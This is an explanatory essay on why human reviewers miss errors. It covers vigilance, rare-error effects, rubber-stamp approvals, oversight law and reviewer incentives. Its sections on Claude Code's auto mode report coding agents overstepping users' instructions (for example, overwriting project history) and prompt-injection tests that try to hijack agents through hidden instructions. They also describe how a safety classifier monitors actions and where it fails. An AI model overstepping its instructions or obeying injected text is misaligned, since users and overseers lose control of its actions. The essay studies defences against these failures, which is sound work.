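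Feedback can test the idea that resources run out, because it makes a task more engaging without providing rest. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, gave 595 students a nine-minute task. Characters flashed up for 40 milliseconds each, and the students had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks, when about half the students saw their accuracy score and the rest saw only a countdown. *d′* fell by 0.17 per block without scores and by 0.03 with them.

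Running out of a mental resource does not easily explain this, since both groups of students had the same rest. The result fits the idea that people decide, perhaps without noticing, how much attention a task deserves. But the task lasted only nine minutes, one character in six was a target, and Robison and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which feedback did not help. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude in *Advances in vigilance research*, based on a collection of recent papers, that no single theory accounts for all the results. In two of those papers, people who were more motivated or interested showed smaller declines.

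### Rare errors and steady machines

Some misses have little to do with how long the reviewer has been working. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists many later experiments that found the same pattern, known as the low-prevalence effect, with materials including letters, mammograms and road hazards. The hospital experiment with seeded cancers showed that expertise does not remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that professional US airport screeners are susceptible too.

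*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of eye-tracking research, reports that airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image. Eye tracking can distinguish weapons the screener never looked at from weapons the screener looked at and dismissed. Both kinds of miss are more likely when weapons are rare, because baggage searchers, much like the radiologists, then look at fewer objects and need more evidence before they call something a weapon.

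Poor results at real airports are consistent with screeners missing more threats when threats are rare, but don't prove it. In one undercover operation, US screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Without a comparison in which threats were common, we can't tell how many of those misses were due to rarity.

Rarity may also explain part of the decline that Mackworth found. Newcomers to a monitoring task tend to expect more signals than there are, and they report fewer as the session goes on and few appear. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supported this as a major reason people's criteria for reporting a signal become stricter. If so, some of what looks like fatigue is people learning how often errors occur. Consistent with this, *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals go on to detect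 more than those who practised with rare ones, even once signals are equally rare for everyone.

A reviewer who supervises a machine learns about the machine as well as the errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested an idea close to Bainbridge's remark about equipment that has long worked well. Forty people used a simple computer flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

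After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. But when watching for malfunctions was their only job, people caught failures very efficiently with either system. This suggests that people with the constant system could still monitor it, and were willing to when they had nothing else to do. When they also had to handle the steering and the fuel, they probably moved their attention to those tasks, which plainly needed it. Most people who review AI output are in a similar position, because they have their own work to finish.

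### Radar rooms, clinics and airports

Nearly all research on vigilance comes from laboratories, where a missed signal harms nobody. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) searched a medical database and counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but they knew of only four done in real work.

Their own study is by far the largest, covering the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, which 360 specialists examined for 46 English screening centres over a year starting in 2012. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years. The computer system recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could work out how many women's mammograms a specialist had examined since their last break, defined as 20 minutes or more without a decision. They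 followed performance up to the 200th woman, which is about two hours of work at the median pace of 36 seconds each.

The specialists became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests, with no significant fall in the cancers they found.

| Women examined since last break | Share recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
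| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Because most recalls are false alarms, overall accuracy improved. The specialists' sensitivity, measured as *d′*, did not fall, but their criterion became stricter. This matches the recent laboratory results, except that here the stricter criterion seems to have led specialists to miss few additional cancers, if any. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists began each session by recalling women with only minimal signs of cancer, and stopped recalling these women as they became stricter. Rest made the criterion less strict again, and after at least eight hours away, specialists started by recalling about 5% of women.

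The data come from a trial that assigned the two readers of some batches to work in opposite orders. The same pattern appeared in both orders, so easier cases late in the batch did not cause it. It also appeared in comparisons limited to sessions of similar length, so fast, confident readers with long sessions are unlikely to have caused it.

A finding of no significant fall does not rule out a small one. In the English study, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women examined, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 100 women, this is a fall of about 4%, with an interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of almost 2%. In a similar Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, detected cancers fell by 0.2 per thousand women, or 5%, over the first 100 cases, and false alarms fell by 10 per thousand, or 19%. This 5% fall lies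 well inside the English interval, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the two results as partly in conflict. The Norwegian radiologists avoided about 50 false alarms for each cancer they no longer found. The Norwegian study did not include cancers that screening had missed, so it could not measure the share of cancers caught.

The other three field studies are small or poorly documented:

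| Setting | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime radar (1944) | A brief Royal Air Force report that does not give the number of operators | Detection fell after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 minutes for aircraft |
| Air traffic radar | 16 operators, with simulated events mixed into live traffic | No decline |
| Airport baggage | Screeners worked for 20 minutes, or for up to 60 minutes with breaks when they chose, while software inserted simulated threats | No difference in threats detected |

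In the baggage study, a decline over time developed when the workload was high, but there was little evidence of one at low and medium workloads.

The steep early drop in Mackworth's laboratory does not carry over to every kind of checking. His signal lasted a moment and came at a time the observer could not control, whereas a mammogram stays in view. The specialists reading the mammograms were also highly experienced and knew that a real woman might have cancer. They could rest when they felt tired, so we can learn little from the English data about people who have to keep going. Performance does decline outside the laboratory when workers cannot set their own pace. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people supervising self-driving cars in realistic conditions became worse at detecting critical events over time.

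### Approving an AI agent's commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which people did very badly with permission prompts in Claude Code. Like a mammogram, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so letting people work at their own pace is not enough to make them review well.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval would not run anything dangerous.

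Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier behind its auto mode, an automated check that decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
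| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. This may be because the commands it allowed were harder to recognise as dangerous.

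The classifier's advantage is hard to judge fully because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, or how many the testers refused. Without these false-alarm rates, it is also impossible to say whether the testers had trouble distinguishing harmful commands from harmless ones (low sensitivity) or needed strong evidence before refusing a command (a strict criterion).

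Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but that may not fully explain the drop. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. People who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, which would make careless testers overrepresented after the fiftieth.

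Even if time on the task caused the whole fall, it explains very few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The extra 36 are 4% of the 910 misses. Among testers who had already seen 50 prompts, about 95 in every 100 missed the command, but 83 of those would have missed it early in a session too. Giving everyone a break after 20 prompts would leave most of the problem in place.

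Something else must explain why 83% of testers approved the command near the beginning, and each of the following explanations would be a tedium failure. Testers may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in other software. The low-prevalence effect probably contributed too, since dangerous commands are rare. Testers also had other work to do, and the requests came from a usually dependable machine. Or they may not have cared, since the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose.

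But some testers may not have understood the command, even though Anthropic calls it clearly dangerous. Nobody measured how often they could catch such a command at their best, so the experiment shows that this check hardly worked, but not whether tedium or inability to judge the command was mainly responsible.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a piece of work. So people using the same tool can respond critically to a different kind of request. Plans come up less often than command prompts, use ordinary language, and affect whether users get what they want. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because users can reject a safe plan if they prefer a different one, while most commands give them no reason to object.

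Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. This suggests people find the prompts a nuisance, whether or not they understand them.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, alongside a claim that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The artificial setting probably lowered the testers' performance, because programmers who could lose their own files have more reason to read the prompt.

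Anthropic's data from real use also support the experiment's result, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may ask Claude to do different things than people who don't. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

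## Approval without review in organisations

The testers who let dangerous commands through could have read them, but some organisations give approvers too many items to read or never show them the evidence. This leads to rubber-stamping, which means approving work without a review that could have changed the decision. Sworn testimony and internal company records describe a few cases in enough detail to ask what the approver could have found by checking the work.

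### The foreclosure affidavits

In about 23 US states, a mortgage company that wants to take a home usually asks a judge to rule without a trial. It supports the request with an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts and the debt. *Foreclosed Justice* (Cox, 2010), written testimony to Congress, explains that the signer must know these facts personally because the affidavit replaces a witness. If the homeowner does not contest the case, the judge sees no other evidence.

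Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage. Cox, a volunteer lawyer for homeowners in Maine, questioned him under oath in June 2010. According to the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan received about 400 documents a day to sign. He compared the amounts owed with the company's computer records, but read no other paragraphs and did not look at the attached exhibits.

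Stephan estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he would have had an average of 72 seconds for each. Some were deeds and mortgage transfers, which may have been quicker, but even at five minutes each he could have completed only 96 affidavits in that time.

Whether more time would have helped depends on the error:

| Error in the paperwork | Could Stephan have found it? |
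|---|---|
| An exhibit is missing | Yes, by looking at the attached pages |
| An amount differs from the computer record | Yes, and he said he checked this every time |
| The computer record is itself wrong | Not from that record, and he did not know how colleagues entered payments or checked them |
| The wrong company claims to own the loan | Sometimes. He certified one loan as GMAC's when the website of Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages, listed it as Freddie Mac's |
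| The loan changed hands in a way its investment trust forbids | Probably not. Cox's project recognised one such case from the trust's rules, which typically fill a document the size of a telephone book |

Stephan had received three days of training, which included no written materials and did not cover how courts use the affidavits. Some signers at other companies knew much less. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts* describes depositions in which many workers said they barely knew what a mortgage was, and some could not define "affidavit". Those workers would have missed most legal errors however much time they had. But several also admitted they knew they were lying when they signed, so ignorance was only part of the problem.

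Approvers also relied on one another. Stephan trusted the outside lawyers who drafted the affidavits to get them right, but they didn't know who would swear to them. A manager at Chase bank testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to the investigative news site ProPublica.

Nobody knows how many of the affidavits were wrong in substance. The mortgage companies called the problems technical defects, and GMAC's parent company said its review so far had found no foreclosure on a borrower who was up to date on payments. Cox disputed this, citing a newspaper report that GMAC had tried three times to foreclose on an Ohio home whose owner had not defaulted. He estimated that judges refused more than 75% of such requests when his project or its partner defended the homeowner. But fewer than 6% of Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one,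 and a judge can refuse a request because of bad paperwork even if the debt is real.

### Cigna's claim denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. An algorithm checks whether the test or procedure in a claim is on Cigna's list of those it accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs rejections in batches.

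Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 rejections took ten seconds.

Nobody can review a medical record in 1.2 seconds, and former employees said the system did not show the doctors any records. The doctors had the training to judge the claims but lacked the evidence. Even with an hour for each claim, they could not have told whether a patient needed the test without seeing the patient's file. Their ceiling detection rate would therefore be very different with and without the file.

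Having the file did not guarantee a good decision either. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor cited his records and upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test justified because it had confirmed a deficiency. The second Cigna doctor may have judged badly or applied a stricter company rule.

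Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone getting care. Cigna declined to answer detailed questions, and former doctors and executives contradicted its account of how the system worked.

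The share of wrong denials is unknown here too. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A congressional committee later cited figures for a different Cigna programme, in which patients ask for approval before treatment. ProPublica reported that patients there appealed about one in five denials and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so at least 16% of all denials in that programme were overturned. The share of wrong denials among the rest could be much lower, because people probably appeal the weakest denials, and these figures may not apply to PXDX.

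### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the system scored every entry from 0 to 8, and the total put the person in one of three categories. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people fell into the first category, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. The rules made it difficult to change a category afterwards, so a low rate of changes would be poor evidence that clerks agreed with the categories.

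A clerk could probably have caught some errors in individual cases. For example, a question about the person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers, and the clerk who had just done the interview might have noticed a wrong answer in the record. But the clerk probably could not have checked the scoring, because, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the government kept its rules secret.

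A later study, *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?", 2021), examined official documents and other data and found that the algorithm failed basic standards for data quality and for the choice and use of its statistical model. Finding such a fault took statistical training and data on many people, so a clerk could not have discovered it by assessing one person more carefully. For this kind of error, the clerks' approval was an incomprehension failure.

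### Why organisations get signatures without reviews

In the US cases, the law required a particular kind of person to take responsibility for the decision. An organisation can appear to meet that requirement with a signature, while a real review may cost more than the decision is worth. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its PXDX list. It expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejection. Former executives said that an ordinary review by a nurse and a doctor can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. At $200 each, properly reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save by rejecting them.

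Organisations often reward speed. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. According to Cox, mortgage companies paid their lawyers a flat fee per foreclosure, graded them on speed and gave substantial bonuses to the fastest. Neither Cox nor ProPublica describes a matching penalty for wrong decisions. The companies also faced few challenges to their mistakes, since most homeowners had no lawyer and most patients were not expected to appeal.

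People can approve documents without reviewing them even when they are not paid by volume. Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department handled. He had hundreds waiting each day and believed he was following company procedure. A written ban may not prevent this either. In 2006 a Florida judge penalised GMAC for similar false affidavits, and the company filed a policy meant to correct the practice, but Cox found it continuing four years later.

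Some reviewers carry responsibility without the power to act on what they find. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a laboratory that tests AI agents on biology research, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others caused. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Time helps when the work is tedious, and training and expertise help when the reviewer cannot judge it. Lack of authority is a separate problem that better detection would not solve. A clerk may know that someone is in the wrong category, for example, and still be unable to change it.

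### What speed and approval rates leave open

Speed alone does not show whether a reviewer skipped the work or was unable to judge it. A doctor signing unread claims and a clerk who does not know what an affidavit is may work equally fast. Given ten minutes with the file, the doctor might catch most errors and the clerk hardly any.

Approval rates have a similar weakness, because more objections are not necessarily better ones. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 laws and other policy documents, Ben Green notes that European regulators treat very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. US judges frequently override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, but Green cites evidence that these overrides increase detention and that judges often treat Black defendants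 more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies require. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveys, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding a token approver. The second kind relies on officials to override algorithms well, and most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that they don't. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

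Policies that demand meaningful involvement usually require the reviewer to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Green also discusses Bainbridge's point that people are poorly equipped to judge a machine chosen because it outperforms them.

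Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they could overrule it. The court upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences. Oversight also shifts blame to the people using the algorithm. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to deploy the system.

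As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages:

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing before using it. It must show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people will oversee the algorithm, experiments must show that they can, first with lay people and then with the officials who will use it. The agency also plans how to monitor them afterwards.
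2. The public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This would suit a fault like the one in Poland, which shows up in data on many people but is almost impossible to see in a single interview. A specialist could check for it once, before thousands of clerks had to work with the result.

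Not all the evidence for Green's first objection clearly shows that "people are unable", because automation bias can come from tedium as well as from an inability to judge the work. Experiments in which people study predictions and still cannot tell good from bad are better evidence of inability. But predictions are especially hard to review, much harder than a missing exhibit, because nobody can yet know whether a defendant will reoffend. Green also acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff managed to override many of an algorithm's errors. Green says it is an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight.

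At the second stage, council members may be no better at judging a validation study than clerks are at judging a score, or they may approve a long report without reading it. Institutional oversight could then fail in the same two ways as the clerks' oversight, though the council would have fewer decisions to review and more time to bring in experts.

Other writers share much of Green's diagnosis but put more weight on improving the reviewer's position. Passi and Singh think AI agents will always need human oversight, because failure is a normal part of how they work, and want the companies that build and deploy them to share the burden. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 commentary, argues that rules should require reviewers to show that they can override the system, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. Green would also keep human review, but wants agencies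 to stop assuming that it works.

### What EU law requires of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with several exceptions. Regulators have said that this rule still applies when the human review is only a token one. To count as human involvement, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. Cigna's doctors would not have met that standard if they made decisions as ProPublica described.

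The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) covers the organisation that uses it.

| Provision | Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A machine may not take certain decisions alone | Neither by its wording, but regulators' guidance covers both |
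| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | The reviewer can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly | Incomprehension |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | The reviewer can stay aware of automation bias | Mainly tedium |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | The reviewer can override the output or stop the system | Neither, but it gives the reviewer authority |
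| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it | Mainly tedium, since two people who cannot judge the match add little |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The organisation assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence | Incomprehension |

The law can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule where it considers the rule disproportionate.

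Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see two problems with the Act's provision on automation bias. It requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias also arises from conditions in the organisation that uses the system, such as how it motivates and organises its staff. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the machine, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Seeding the work with known errors could help with the second problem, but Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

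Delays to those standards are one reason why the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them, so in December 2026 organisations have no legal duty to comply with Articles 14 and 26. GDPR Article 22 already applies. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
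| Systems that are products, or safety components of products, under listed EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The rules generally do not apply to a system already in use before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The same regulation also weakened the Act's duty on staff training. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

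## Keeping capable reviewers attentive

When reviewers could find the errors but have stopped looking, a designer needs to either give them fewer checks or give them a better reason to do the checks carefully. The designer should start by cutting the number of checks, because that does not depend on anyone's willpower. With rewards and rules, reviewers still have to overcome the dullness of the work every day.

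### Ask for fewer approvals

Many approvals are for actions that could do little harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic sorts actions by the damage they could do. Reading and searching files needs no check because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can inspect and undo them later. Auto mode checks only actions that could do more harm, such as shell commands and changes outside the project.

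Skipping some reviews means missing the errors they would have caught, which may be few. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 14% of the 200 errors in 10,000 items. If the safest half of the items contains 20 of those errors, skipping that half saves 5,000 reviews and loses about three catches. Reviewers would still catch more errors overall if the lighter load raised their catch rate on the other 180 from 14% to 16%.

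More review could even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a guard that scores the risk of a coding agent's actions, sends the riskier ones to a person and lets the rest through. The test set had 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. After *n* reviews, reliability is

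*r(n)* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* at 25, the reviewer reaches the 20% floor at the 65th review. Past a certain point, sending the reviewer more low-risk actions uses up attention needed for the dangerous ones.

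Turan says that the fatigue curve is assumed, not measured, and that the result follows from it. The result also depends on volume, because if the agent took only 50 actions and *C* was 50, the reviewer would never tire and should see everything. Real reviewers have not behaved much like the curve. The English mammogram specialists showed no clear fall in cancers found over 200 cases, and the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment started at 17%, not 100%. The simulation is a good reason to measure how detection changes with workload, but not to adopt 64% as a target.

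Workload can also grow faster than accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper argues that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity, so an organisation may have to limit how much work reaches them.

### Let an automated check take the routine ones

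Coding agents moved in this direction in 2026. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Customers on the Enterprise plan at first had to opt in. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

The classifier behind auto mode is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews what the first one blocked, which cuts these false alarms to 0.4% but also approves more actions that should be blocked. In 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the two stages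 together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true figure for the two stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. Reviewers who catch 14% of the dangerous actions would stop about three. A classifier with these rates would stop about 17, along with 40 harmless ones. If a person then reviewed only the 57 blocked actions, nearly one in three would be dangerous, so the reviewer would no longer be looking for something rare. But nobody would review the three or so dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

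In practice most blocked actions don't go to a person, because Claude first looks for a safer way to do the job. People still decide in these situations:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude finds no safer route after a block | It can ask the user for permission |
| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Claude Code returns to manual approval |
| The agent tries to send code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier should never approve this, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |
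| A high-stakes change to a live system | Anthropic recommends that the user review it |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so it makes sense to ask them whether they agreed.

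Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack the agents. Each Claude model tested in auto mode faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks turned off, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The Codex results are more informative, because attacks on the same OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

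The main drawback of an automated check is that people stop watching what it allows. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt. Somebody also has to notice if the classifier stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised long ago about alarms. Regularly testing the classifier with known dangerous actions would help.

### Seed errors and give feedback

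Some items will still need a human reviewer. An organisation can seed errors to measure how well a check works. Seeded errors can also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare and giving reviewers feedback.

Airports test screeners on the job with threat image projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it. Screeners soon learn whether they caught the fake, whereas real threats are too rare to teach them much. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, argue that the system should improve detection because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and because feedback motivates screeners. This inference is reasonable and fits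 the laboratory results on feedback since Mackworth, but it does not rest on a comparison of airports with and without the system.

The fakes are not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images, and the screeners found a visual fault or an implausible scenario in 34% of them. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. A screener who learns to look for such faults is not practising how to find real threats. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags.

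The 34% figure probably overstates how many fakes screeners recognize at work, because in the study they could display a frame around the fake item and the researchers asked them about each kind of fault. When asked for a general impression, the screeners judged only 14% artificial. The effect on the scores may also be modest. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats, so even if they caught every unrealistic one, they still caught about 82% of the rest. A bigger concern is that the realistic fakes may not be as well hidden as a real attacker's weapon would be.

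### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that paying reviewers for each item they get right becomes more expensive as the machine improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the machine rarely errs, a reviewer who approves everything unread is nearly always right and collects nearly all the pay. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, a rational manager may then delay better AI or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The manager may also drop the review and accept occasional failures.

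Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. In their simplest example, a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches that share of the machine's errors, so *q(e)* = *e*, and the effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct item, the reviewer's expected gain per item is

*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort adds *Rp* to expected pay for each unit of effort and *e* to the cost. The reviewer therefore stops at *e* = *Rp*. To get reviewers to catch half the errors, the employer has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*:

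| Machine's error rate *p* | Pay per correct item | Expected cost per item with seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.002 | 250 | 0.25 |

The effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per item. At the lower error rate, the employer pays 2,000 times that amount, almost all of it for items the machine got right.

Ordinary spot checks don't lower the expected cost per item. If the employer checks a random tenth of the items and pays only for those, the reward for each has to be ten times as large. A randomly chosen item is no more likely than any other to contain an error.

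The proof for linear pay works the same way for other cost and detection curves. Effort improves accuracy only when the machine has erred, so the gain in accuracy from a little more effort is proportional to *p*. To cover that effort, the reward for accuracy must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is now a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Pay cannot be negative in the model, so the expected payment must also be at least of order 1/*p*. For other payment rules based only on accuracy, such as a bonus for beating a target, Yin and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. If reviewers are indifferent to risk, a fall in *p* from 0.02 to 0.002 raises this minimum by about 60%, compared with a tenfold rise under linear pay. Both minimums grow without limit as *p* approaches zero.

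The ban on negative pay matters a great deal. If the employer could instead fine reviewers for each missed error, the fine would have to be 25 at the higher error rate and 250 at the lower one. Reviewers would incur it so rarely that it would cost them an average of 0.25 per item in both cases. But it would be hard to find people who will accept a fine hundreds of times what they earn per item.

The general proof also assumes that the employer keeps the same payment rule as the machine improves. An employer who can change the rule could instead pay one bonus for a long batch with no errors. In the example with *p* at 0.002, a bonus of about 412 for 500 correct items would produce the same effort for about 0.50 per item. But someone would have to verify all 500 items, and a reviewer who made the desired effort would still lose the bonus 39% of the time.

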